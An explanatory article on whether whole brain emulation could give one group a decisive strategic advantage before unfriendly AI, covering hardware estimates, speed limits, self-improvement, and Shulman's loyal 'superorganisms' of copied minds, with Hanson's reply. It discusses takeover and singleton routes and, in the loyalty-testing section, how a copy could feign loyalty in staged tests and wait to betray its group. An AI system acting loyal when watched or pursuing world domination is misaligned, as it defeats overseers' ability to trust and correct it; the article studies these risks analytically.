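# Whole brain emulation as a route to decisive strategic advantage, and whether it could come before unfriendly AI

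## What are whole brain emulation, decisive strategic advantage and unfriendly AI?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model of it that behaves much as the original did. This description follows Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the roadmap from which the field still takes its definitions. If this worked on a human being, the copy would have that person's memories, skills and loyalties. Each running copy is called an emulation, though older writing often uses "upload" or "em". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and in May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, said this was "likely a few decades away".

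Whole brain emulation matters for world politics because an emulation would be software, which people can copy and run on faster machines. Whoever had the first human emulation might soon have a supply of skilled and trusted thinking that no rival could match. Some writers believe this could be enough to win control of the world (a decisive strategic advantage), and that the winner could then stop anyone from building an AI whose goals conflict with human survival (an unfriendly AI). Others think that the advantage would be smaller, that it would be dangerous in itself, or that AI will arrive before emulation.

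### Copying a brain in three steps

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the model.

To scan a dead brain, technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). The slices have to be this thin because the finest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. The method destroys the brain. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes gentler routes, such as tiny devices that each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place, or a scanner that could read a living brain from outside at the level of single synapses (the junctions between neurons). Chalmers did not expect such a scanner soon. The first person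 copied will therefore probably be someone who has already died or who agrees to die in order to be scanned.

Interpretation turns the images into a description that a computer can use. Software lines up the slices, follows each cell from one slice to the next, marks the synapses, sorts the neurons into types and estimates the strength of each connection. Part of the result is a connectome, a complete map of the neurons and the connections between them. To run, the map also needs a functional model, the rules for how neurons respond to signals and how their connections change over time. Those rules come largely from experiments on living brains, so Zanichelli and colleagues list the core capabilities differently from the 2008 roadmap: first recording live brain activity, then mapping, then running the model in a body. Electron microscope images show little of the chemistry that sets the strength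 of a synapse, so even a perfect set of slices could leave out values that the model needs.

To run the model, a computer updates the state of every simulated neuron from moment to moment. The emulation also needs a body and surroundings, real or virtual. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected an emulation cut off from the world to go mad or attempt suicide, but thought that even crude eyes and fingers would let it do useful work such as mathematics or writing novels.

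Emulation doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Hanson compares it to "porting" software, since a programmer who understands the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without knowing how the program works. Emulation is therefore a separate route to human-level machine thought, and could in principle succeed even if AI research were stuck. It does assume what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which a simple summary is enough. A turbulent fluid has no such level, and if brains are like that, emulation is infeasible. Most participants at the Oxford workshop behind the roadmap guessed that the right level lay between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them, but two suspected that a first emulation would have to go down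 to protein complexes. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the question unresolved.

The roadmap also defines levels of success, the lowest of which is a "parts list" of the brain. Higher levels include an emulation that shows generic human behaviour, then one that keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills, then one that can do that person's job. The argument about strategic advantage depends on reaching the last two of these, but not the levels above them, which concern whether the emulation is conscious and whether it is the same person as the original. Those questions matter a great deal to potential volunteers and to the ethics of emulation, but a copy that plans and invents as the original would have done has much the same effect on its rivals whatever the answers.

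### What falls short of an emulation

A simulation reproduces a system's behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the causes of that behaviour. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition, a brain has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outward behaviour is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the brain if the same inputs lead to the same behaviour within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so no copy would track its original for long. The roadmap therefore offers a softer standard, under which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

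Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine its writer's brain. Max Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture. The distinction matters to a group that plans to entrust its security to thousands of copies of one trusted colleague, because an imitation that matches the colleague on familiar questions gives little assurance about unfamiliar ones.

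Neuromorphic AI borrows principles from the brain without copying any person. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, warns that an AI built from a few such insights might be very unlike a human. A partial brain emulation, a working model of some of the brain's mechanisms, could supply those insights long before anyone could copy a whole person. Today's large AI models are de novo AI, which engineers design or train without copying a brain at all.

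### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, quotes the definition as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination", then tightens it by requiring the holder to have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. The holder need not be an AI. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, points out that his contenders include people, governments and emulated brains.

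A decisive strategic advantage requires much more than being the strongest, and being able to destroy the world is not enough either. A country can have the world's largest economy and best army and still have to bargain with a poor country that has nuclear missiles. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligent AI, states that a decisive military advantage from AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. The same condition applies to emulations. The requirements also change over time. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

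The nearest historical case is the early Cold War. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how an actor might gain such a position, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war, but President Eisenhower balked at the expected deaths, and the opportunity ended once the Soviet Union had bombers and then missiles. Whether the United States ever held a decisive advantage depends on the definition. Bostrom separates the ability to dominate from the willingness to do it. The essay requires both the power and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. Bostrom's definition seems more useful for emulation, because a group might gain the power and then decline to use it.

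If the holder of a decisive strategic advantage uses it, the result may be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world republic with a great variety of independent people and groups. States might build one by agreement rather than conquest. One of Bostrom's examples is a "transcending upload", a human mind copied to a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent. Bostrom finds some singletons attractive because they could solve problems of global coordination, such as arms races.

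This vocabulary has since spread to policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a national race for a decisive strategic advantage through AI as a bad plan that some key decision-makers take seriously.

### Unfriendly AI

An unfriendly AI is a very capable AI whose goals conflict with human survival or human values, even if it has no hatred of people. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that anything intelligent with goals rearranges the world to suit them, and that the more intelligent it is, the more deeply it can do so. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do.) Most large-scale rearrangements would kill us. Salamon adds that only a narrow part of the vast range of possible goals leaves human life in place, so designing a powerful AI with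 such goals is difficult and requires precision. The publisher's summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares our position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

The most disputed step is the claim that it is so hard to aim an AI at chosen goals. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a recent book, makes this claim. In a review of the book, a former AI company researcher likens the companies' present methods to "alchemy".

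Emulations look attractive by contrast because they would start with human motives. Salamon calls them "a relatively known quantity" compared with AIs, but concedes, while showing a slide of soldiers marching, that human motives have downsides.

### How the question developed

In a 1994 essay, Hanson asked what would happen to wages, population and human values if emulations arrived before anyone could write human-level AI. This raised the order of arrival as an economic question. The 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, examined what scanning, modelling and computing power emulation would require, and how to tell whether it had worked. The workshop deliberately left the social consequences aside.

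Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied those consequences in 2010 and 2011. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) asked how copies of the same person would treat one another and how their cooperation would affect the balance of power. Salamon and Shulman asked whether emulation would be a safer starting point for building AI and, if so, whether anyone could make emulation come first. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed emulation alongside AI and other routes to minds far beyond the human level. He also asked when a single project could get far ahead of all others, and compared a world that gets emulation first with one that goes straight to AI.

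### The argument in six premises

Put together, these strands make an argument that none of the early works states in quite this form:

1. Emulation multiplies thinking. Fast hardware and cheap copying give the first group to succeed far more skilled thought per calendar year than any rival has.
2. Copies can act as one. They hold to shared aims and do not split into factions. Shulman's "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group, are the extreme case.
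3. Thinking can become physical power, through weapons, industry or molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products by placing molecules precisely.
4. The lead holds against rivals. Nobody steals the technology, catches up or attacks before the advantage is decisive.
5. The holder can reduce the danger from AI, either by preventing unfriendly AI or by building a safe one.
6. Emulation can come first, before someone builds the dangerous AI that it is supposed to guard against.

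The full argument needs every premise to be true. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about 26%. In a more modest version, close to Salamon's, a group with a few years' lead uses fast emulations to do careful safety research before competitors force it to act, and nobody takes over the world. This version depends on premises 1, 5 and 6, needs the lead to last only for a while, and mostly doesn't need premise 3.

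Premises 1 to 4 don't specify who holds the advantage or what they want, so anyone who finds them convincing as a plan has the same reason to fear a tyrant. The people who developed the argument knew this. Bostrom warned that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, because no outside state is left to compete with it, invade it or take in its refugees. Salamon listed totalitarianism among the stable states the world could end up in. In Shulman's account, a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of one saved mind, replacing each copy before its loyalties could drift. It could use them to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

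## How much more thinking could emulated people do?

An emulation could think faster than a person, its owners could run many copies of it, and it might eventually become smarter than the original. If N emulations run at S times human speed for L calendar years, each does S × L years of thinking, and together they do N × S × L person-years.

In 2011, Salamon gave the example of the nuclear bomb, which the United States built four years before any other country. If a group had the same lead when it achieved emulation, and enough hardware to run its emulations a thousand times faster than people think, those four years would give the emulations 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures. An emulation at that speed gets through a year in under nine hours, so the group would gain more than five years on rivals who took a weekend off.

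Only the thinking speeds up, so such an emulation would wait six weeks of its own time for a program that runs for an hour. Salamon counted this as an advantage, because emulated researchers could keep better track of the AI programs they were testing. But work that depends on ordinary computers or laboratory experiments gains much less than the formula suggests.

Salamon assumed the hardware rather than estimating it. Whether 4,000 years is realistic depends on how many chips one emulated brain would need and how fast those chips could run it.

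### The hardware for one emulation

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, roughly estimates that one emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100-class AI chips, cost about $40,000 an hour, and run at most about five times as fast as a person. The author used Anthropic's Claude for much of the arithmetic, and Claude wrote the appendices with the detailed working.

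The calculation starts from a model with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Every neuron has five compartments, each with its own electrical state, and synapses grow briefly stronger or weaker with use. Updating everything every tenth of a millisecond takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per second, 98% of them for synapses. About 200,000 H100s could do that much arithmetic. But in practice the chips would spend most of their time fetching data, since they would have to read every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second, so the author raises the count to between 400,000 and a million.

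Nearly all of this computation is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, and at more than 99.9% of the updates nothing has happened at the synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. The author expects this to cut the total computation by a factor of 10 to 50, and expects using less precise numbers to halve it again. About 5,000 chips could then do the arithmetic for one emulation at human speed.

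Even an idle synapse takes up memory, because the program must keep its strength, target and recent history ready for the next signal. For the whole brain, that comes to roughly 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes). An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so it takes about 40,000 of them just to hold the brain. The memo's central figure of 20,000 chips depends on a further assumption, that the model can drop many of its weakest synapses. The author concedes that nobody has validated this for detailed brain simulations.

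Because memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, the chips have spare computing power, and a modest speed-up adds almost nothing to the cost. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, a post about how slowly emulations might choose to run, explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory. A group that has bought 20,000 chips for their memory, and needs only 5,000 of them for arithmetic at human speed, can run its emulation at four or five times human speed on the same machines.

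Past that point, the chips are hard to keep synchronized. Each chip must finish its share of a time step and exchange signals with the others before any chip can start the next step. At human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) to complete a step. They have 20 at five times human speed and 10 at ten times. With 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At ten times human speed, the chips would therefore fall behind even before exchanging signals.

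Beyond roughly a fivefold speed-up, running the emulation faster requires more chips, so that each has fewer neurons to update. This design stops working at a hundredfold, because the whole step then lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and come back. Adding chips doesn't shorten that delay. Salamon's thousandfold speed-up is well beyond this limit. Even with a perfect network, updating the neurons of one emulation at that speed would take about 2.3 million H100s.

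### How far to trust these figures

The memo's starting point agrees with the State of Brain Emulation Report. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the report's online summary, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human-scale model would need about 10¹⁹ operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory. They name memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the memo's author used their data for the computing resources needed for each neuron and synapse.

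In the full report, Zanichelli and colleagues are much more cautious. They call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and repeat the 2008 roadmap's range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. If a faithful copy needs hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five, memory and computing needs rise with them. Event-driven programs may also save less computation than hoped in a dense, active network, and detailed neuron models are hard to run that way.

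Their reference models also leave out long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that are thought to underlie learning. An emulation without it couldn't form new memories, and a researcher who can't remember last week's work would gain little from a long lead. To include these changes, the memo's author roughly doubles both the memory per synapse and the computing. That seems a reasonable guess at what the rules for these changes would need, but neuroscientists haven't worked out those rules.

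Actual simulations fall far short of the calculation. The largest that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, by Lu and colleagues, used 14,012 graphics chips to run 86 billion simplified neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third of the number in the memo's model. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. At that pace, an emulation would experience two or three weeks during a four-year lead. Newer chips would do better, since those had only 16 gigabytes of memory each, but reaching five times real time would require a speedup of 300 to 600 times. The memo's author also found no published test of sending nerve signals among tens of thousands of chips, so the fivefold limit is still only a calculation.

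### The four-year lead again

The memo uses a projection from *AI 2027* that the world will have AI chips equal to about 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. If the memo's central figures are right, one per cent of that stock, equal to a million H100s, could run 50 emulations at five times human speed. Together they would do as much thinking each year as 250 people. Over a four-year lead, each emulation would live through 20 years, and the group would do 1,000 person-years of thinking.

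The author calls 1% a generous share. A government that believed world domination was at stake might well seize more, but even the entire stock would run only 5,000 emulations, doing the thinking of 25,000 people, which is fewer than big companies employ. The 50 emulations that 1% would run would cost about $17.5 billion a year. At that price, an hour of emulated thought costs 40 to 200 times as much as an hour from a senior professional who charges $200.

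Twenty years is still useful for the modest version of the argument, in which the group only does safety research, but it seems like little time in which to take over the world.

A rival could use the same hardware to run AI. The memo estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 if future models need 100 chips each. Emulation then gives its owner more thinking than the rival only if one person at five times normal speed is worth more than that many AIs. The author thinks this is unlikely for almost any task that doesn't specifically require a human. Trust might be one reason to require a human, since a group may prefer 50 colleagues whose motives it knows to 100,000 AIs whose motives it doesn't. But that argument is about the quality of the help and abandons the claim that emulation supplies more of it.

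### Cheaper models and special hardware

All of this would change if engineers found a much cheaper way to run the same person. The table uses the memo's price of $2 per chip-hour and its fivefold speed, and varies only the number of chips per emulation. The first three rows cover the memo's range, and the last two use a hundredth and a thousandth of its central estimate.

| Chips per emulation | Emulations on a million chips | Cost per hour of thought | Person-years in a four-year lead |
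|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 25 | $16,000 | 500 |
| 20,000 | 50 | $8,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | $4,000 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 5,000 | $80 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 50,000 | $8 | 1,000,000 |

If an emulation needed only about 500 chips, a fortyfold saving, its work would cost the same as a $200-an-hour professional's. With a thousandfold saving, a group that held 1% of the world's chips would gain as much thinking each year as a quarter of a million people do. Salamon's argument would then recover much of its force, though more because of the number of emulations than their speed.

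There are reasons to expect some savings in computation. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a 2008 blog post, quotes Hanson's view that a project's engineers would try many shortcuts, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected them to find "several orders of magnitude" of savings easily, and then to find further savings much harder. The 2026 memo cites Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second might be enough to match the brain's cognitive work, which is hundreds of times less than the memo's event-driven model uses. On that estimate, a machine might do the same kind of thinking with less computation, but that isn't quite the same as running the same person with less computation.

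Engineers might find a version that needs less computation through distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to reproduce what the full emulation does. The memo's author guesses that this could work with a reasonable amount of computation for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but is much less confident about how their beliefs and memories would develop over months or years. To capture that, engineers might have to run the full emulation for years of its own time to produce the training data. A distilled copy might also go wrong on unfamiliar questions, like the language model trained on a diary. It would have better data to learn from if engineers could train it on the activity of each brain region as well as on what the person said and did.

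The other hope is special hardware, namely neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and are naturally event-driven. Zanichelli and colleagues mention Hala Point, an Intel system at Sandia National Laboratories with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such machines would have enough neurons for a human brain, but storage is again the obstacle, because it would take about 1,300 to hold 170 trillion synapses.

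Waiting for ordinary chips to improve helps only so much, because they have improved fastest in arithmetic, which is where emulation least needs improvement. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Going from a fivefold to a thousandfold speed-up requires a 200-fold gain, which would take about ten years at the pace of arithmetic and more than thirty at the pace of the links. Even the longer estimate may be optimistic, because a very fast emulation depends on how quickly each message arrives, and the figure for links measures only how much data they can carry.

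### Why it matters what comes last

In a talk on the economics of emulation, Hanson said that a group needs the computers, the brain scan and the functional model before it can run a useful emulation. How sudden the change will be depends on which of these arrives last.

If sufficient computing power is the last requirement to be met, scientists will already have the scan and the functional model but no machine that can run them well. The first emulation fills a huge data centre and perhaps thinks more slowly than the person it came from. It gets faster and cheaper to run over several years as chips improve. The group that owns it gains little at first, and its rivals can foresee these improvements.

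If scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement for emulation to be met, chips will have been building up in the meantime. Once the emulation works, its owners can run it on all the hardware they can buy or commandeer. Salamon made this point about AI in general, arguing that if software is the bottleneck, a world that has accumulated hardware could go quickly from the first digital mind to billions of copies.

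Emulation may be especially prone to such a jump because a nearly correct emulation could be almost useless. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested to Hanson that emulation technology might improve all over the world while the emulations crossed a "very sharp threshold" in how well they ran, causing a sudden and concentrated economic shock. Hanson, who is usually sceptical of sudden takeovers, replied "Exactly."

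Present evidence favours the sudden version. Salamon thought in 2011 that computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short guide to the report, places the main barrier in the same area. It says that researchers lack enough good experimental data, and that this holds them back more than hardware or algorithms do.

This exposes a weakness in the memo's calculation. The memo estimates how many emulations could run on the chips of 2025 to 2027, but it also predicts that without AGI no one will emulate a human brain before the mid-2040s. Salamon's example assumed that the hardware would already exist when emulation became possible. If the stock of chips doubled every two years after 2027, by 2045 it would be about 500 times larger, and 1% of it would run about 25,000 emulations instead of 50. The number would be lower if memory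 kept growing more slowly than arithmetic, and the owners of the chips would presumably be using them for AI. Still, if emulation arrives that late, the memo's totals look much more like a lower bound than a forecast.

The limit on speed should hold up better than the limit on numbers, because it comes from delays between chips that adding more chips doesn't shorten. A late breakthrough would then produce a very large workforce of moderately fast people. This advantage differs from Salamon's 4,000 years because a large workforce can try many ideas at once, but in some research each step depends on the one before. 25,000 people living through 20 years can't always replace a few who live through 4,000.

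### Could an emulation make itself smarter?

A small amount of much better thinking might matter more than a large amount of ordinary human thinking. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) describes how one emulation might become far more intelligent than everyone else. Its owners, or the emulation itself, enhance it by running it faster, giving it more computing resources or streamlining its architecture. Beyond a certain point it is clever enough to find its own next improvement, and each improvement makes it better at finding another. If this happens suddenly, the emulation reaches superhuman intelligence while everybody else is still at roughly the human level. It could then invent new technologies quickly, and could stop anyone else from being emulated if it wished. Bostrom lists this as a possible disaster because the future might then reflect the wishes of one selfish person.

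The scenario depends on that condition. Bostrom doesn't estimate how quickly emulations would improve themselves, and Turchin, in *First human upload as AI Nanny*, argues that they would hardly do so at all. Turchin proposes using an emulated person to police the world against dangerous AI, so he considers slow self-improvement a safety feature. An emulation would be a program of about 10¹⁵ bytes that nobody designed, and with a working memory no larger than ours, it couldn't hold enough of its own workings in mind to redesign them. Its owners could speed it up or give it something like a stimulant drug, but Turchin expects only marginal gains. He thinks even a thousandfold speed-up would multiply performance by only about log(1000).

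The formula can't be right as it stands. With logarithms to base ten, a fivefold speed-up would multiply performance by 0.7, making the faster thinker worse than the original. It is better read as a claim about diminishing returns, which is plausible for problems that a person wouldn't solve however long they had, but much less plausible for work that just takes many hours, such as searching a large program for faults.

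The point about complexity is stronger, but it applies mainly to an emulation that tries to improve itself by understanding itself. Teams of engineers already maintain software far too large for any one of them to understand fully, and trial and error doesn't require understanding. Salamon agrees that the brain looks like "spaghetti code", but points out that evolution improved it by trying variations, and that people could do the same with an emulation's biology or education and copy whatever worked. Turchin accepts that such methods, or merging several emulations, could eventually lead to superintelligence, but doubts that most of them would do so explosively.

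Trial and error would be slow by the memo's estimates. Each variant would need 20,000 chips, and a change that took a year to show its effects would need ten weeks of testing at fivefold speed. With a million chips, a group could test 250 such variants in a calendar year. Most of them would probably do harm. According to the memo, antidepressants, lost sleep and a small variation in a single enzyme all measurably affect how people feel, remember or think, and making someone much cleverer is a far larger intervention than any of these.

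A feedback loop that reduces the computing each emulation needs seems more likely than one that makes emulations more intelligent. A later summary of the 2008 post describes the project copying its own engineers once emulations run faster than people, and the copies keep improving the emulation software. They would only have to find out which details the model can do without, not what makes a brain clever. At first the loop would be weak, because 250 person-years a year adds little to a project that might already employ thousands of people. After a hundredfold reduction in computing, the same chips would supply 25,000 person-years a year and the emulated engineers would do most of the work, though by then they might have used up the reductions that Hanson expected to be easy.

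Another advantage of cutting costs is that, if it succeeds, it leaves the person unchanged, while enhancement may not. Salamon warned that once people start editing emulated brains, the results "can become inhuman fast". A group that had chosen emulation because it knew its colleague's motives would then have to find out what the edited version wanted.

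## Could copies of one person act as a single loyal group?

Copies of one person can come to want different things even if nobody edits them. Two emulations made from one scan are identical only at the start. If one spends a year on weapons research and the other spends it negotiating with a foreign government, they may end up with different friends and different opinions about what their group should do. A plan that relies on 50 or 25,000 copies of a trusted colleague needs some way to keep them loyal.

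In 2010, Shulman proposed that copies of one person could form a "superorganism", a group whose members accept deletion whenever it serves the group's aims. The group could then save, copy, test and restart its members as freely as any other software. Shulman expects this to make them more productive and easier to trust than emulations who each want to stay alive.

### Saving, testing and replacing copies

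People work much better at some times than at others, so a superorganism would save an emulation's state at regular intervals and choose the state from when it was working best, perhaps rested and absorbed in the job. For each short task, the group would start a copy from that state, delete it when the task was done and give the hardware to the next copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The estimate seems reasonable, since a full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, and working around the clock would by itself multiply output by about four.

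The group could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, build the next generation from the best performers, and delete the rest. It could test changes to the brain software in the same way. Since most changes would probably do harm, Shulman considers such experiments feasible only if the group can delete the failures. The gains from training would accumulate, unlike the one-time gain from always working at one's best. But a project with room for only 50 emulations couldn't run experiments of this size.

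To check loyalty, Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. Copies of one saved state share its motives, so a single round of testing covers all of them. Staged situations look especially useful because, unlike a human employee, each new copy would have no memory of earlier tests. The group could offer a copy a bribe, delete it, and offer the next copy a larger bribe.

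However, the original person may have known about these tests before the scan. Someone who planned to betray the group could resolve to act loyally in any situation that might be staged, and wait. Inspecting the software would expose the plan if anyone knew how to read motives from a brain, but engineers may well have copied the brain without understanding how it thinks. They might still learn to recognise the activity that goes with lying by studying copies told to lie. Shulman gives no evidence about how well any of this would work.

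Motives that pass every test can still change with experience. Shulman therefore proposes that each copy agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state. In principle this gives the group any number of workers with the same fixed motives.

Replacing workers with fresh copies discards everything they learned. Suppose a group has a four-year lead, runs its emulations at five times human speed, and replaces each one after a week of its own time. Each job then passes through more than 1,000 copies, all starting with the same saved memories. A guard could work this way, but a scientist probably couldn't, because the last copy would have only a week to catch up on 20 years of notes.

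Shulman allows for longer work by saving a new state after a copy has learned a subject, then making short-lived copies from that state. But the learning could also change what the copy wants. The group would have to test each new saved state as thoroughly as the first, and shifts too small to notice could add up over many rounds. Running copies at high speed makes this worse, because it gives an emulated researcher many more subjective years in which to change their mind before the lead runs out.

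### Why competition might favour such groups

Shulman argues that superorganisms would spread even if nobody set out to create them. As long as emulated workers earn more than their hardware costs to rent, making more of them is profitable, so their numbers grow until wages fall to that cost. A family of copies with even a modest advantage in productivity can then outbid the others for computers. Emulations who insist on staying alive are less productive, so they can no longer afford the hardware they run on.

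Superorganisms would also find it easier to profit from their improvements. A group that spends heavily on training a better worker loses most of the benefit if that worker copies itself without limit, because wages then collapse. Patents and copyrights might help, but the incentive for piracy would be greater than for any software today, because emulated labour would be such a large share of business spending. Members of a superorganism would limit their copying voluntarily, so the group would not need courts to enforce the limit.

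Shulman argues that banning all this might put a country at a severe disadvantage. If an emulation economy doubled every few weeks, as Hanson thinks it might, a country without such a ban could soon dominate the rest. That country might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where a surprise attack would completely destroy the victim but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If the inhabitants care about their own survival, a 90% chance of death makes the attack a disaster for each of them. For a superorganism, the loss would be no worse than everyday deletion, because it could replace its dead members on new hardware built with "the spoils of war".

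The example shows why a superorganism might be hard to deter, but it leaves out the cost of replacing hardware. A weapon kills emulations by destroying their backups and the computers they run on. If each emulation needs around 20,000 chips, replacing 90% of the population means rebuilding most of the country's data centres, and perhaps its power stations and chip factories too. If the attack has completely destroyed the other side, there may be little left to seize to pay for this, and any third country that stayed out of the war would be far stronger than the winner. The living people who own the emulations would also be among the 90% killed, and they could not be restored from a file.

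A cyberattack avoids some of these problems. Bostrom and Shulman point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that an attacker who hacks or replaces a country's digital minds, and leaves the hardware intact, can take over its production. Massacring a human population would destroy that production. This gives any attacker more reason to strike, whether or not it is a superorganism.

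### Soldiers, voters and treaty inspectors

A government staffed by copies of one loyal person could watch its population very closely. Shulman suggests there might be one such copy for every other resident. The copies could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or limits on experiments with emulations, but they could equally well keep a tyrant in power. The method looks strongest for guards and police, because much of their work consists of short, repetitive tasks that they lose little by forgetting.

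Uniformity is also a weakness, because an argument or trick that turns one copy against the group should work on every other copy in the same state. An enemy who stole a single copy could test thousands of approaches on it, as the group did when testing for loyalty, and then use the one that worked on the others. Members of a human army are less reliable on average, but they don't all fail in the same way.

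Loyal copies might also gain power peacefully by voting. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, one commenter proposes treating all copies of a person as a single citizen with one vote. Another objects that copies differ from their original to varying degrees, so the law would have to set how much a copy must change before it leaves the group and gains its own rights.

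Copies might even let rival states trust each other. A treaty against dangerous technology does little without inspections, but an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating also sees enough to plan an attack. In Shulman's scheme, each government consists of copies of a different person, and the two sides form inspection teams that include copies of both people. The teams run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and all members can examine the same sensor feeds. Each member can independently alert the world to a violation. Their messages have to be public, and short enough that nobody can hide a code in them. The teams also return regularly to a saved state, so they don't take the host country's secrets home.

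Shulman thinks that many superorganisms could join such an arrangement until it amounted to a singleton. If so, emulation could help restrain dangerous AI without anyone having to conquer the world.

Most of the benefit doesn't depend on superorganisms. A state needs one person it trusts to inspect honestly, who is also willing to forget the inspection. The rest of its government could be ordinary people. Bostrom and Shulman describe a simpler version for private computers, in which a digital inspector with full access reports only whether it found criminal activity and then discards its memories of the inspection.

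Whoever owns the computer that runs the emulated inspectors might alter their program, show them false images or secretly record what they saw. Shulman assumes protection against tampering without explaining how to achieve it. Inspectors would also have to find any hidden data centre before searching it, and Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that cryptography may make some things easier to hide.

### Hanson's reply

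Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but disputes that shared values are an easy way to achieve it, or that they would unite groups anywhere near the size of a civilisation.

People with identical values can still coordinate badly, for instance because they have different information or misjudge what the others are about to do. A commenter on Hanson's post adds that it matters which values the copies share. If the original puts their own survival first, so will every copy, and they will disagree about which of them should survive.

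History also suggests that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Hanson observes that successful species and organisations often achieve a lot of loyalty on small scales but much less on larger ones. The parts of one animal's brain share values more than the members of its species do, and a team or firm is more united than a nation. Hanson thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that takes almost no effort to install in every part of a large system. If values are instead closely connected to the rest of the mind, they may change as each copy adapts to its own job, and detecting and reversing the changes could take a lot of effort.

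Restarting everyone from a single template would prevent this, but Hanson expects it to greatly reduce innovation. The copy that is best on average across all tasks may be much worse at each one than a specialist. If the group lets its copies specialise, it may be hard to combine everything they learn in one mind. Hanson also doubts that training could make people much more loyal without weakening something else, such as mental agility, because evolution and culture have long been fitting human minds to loyal teams.

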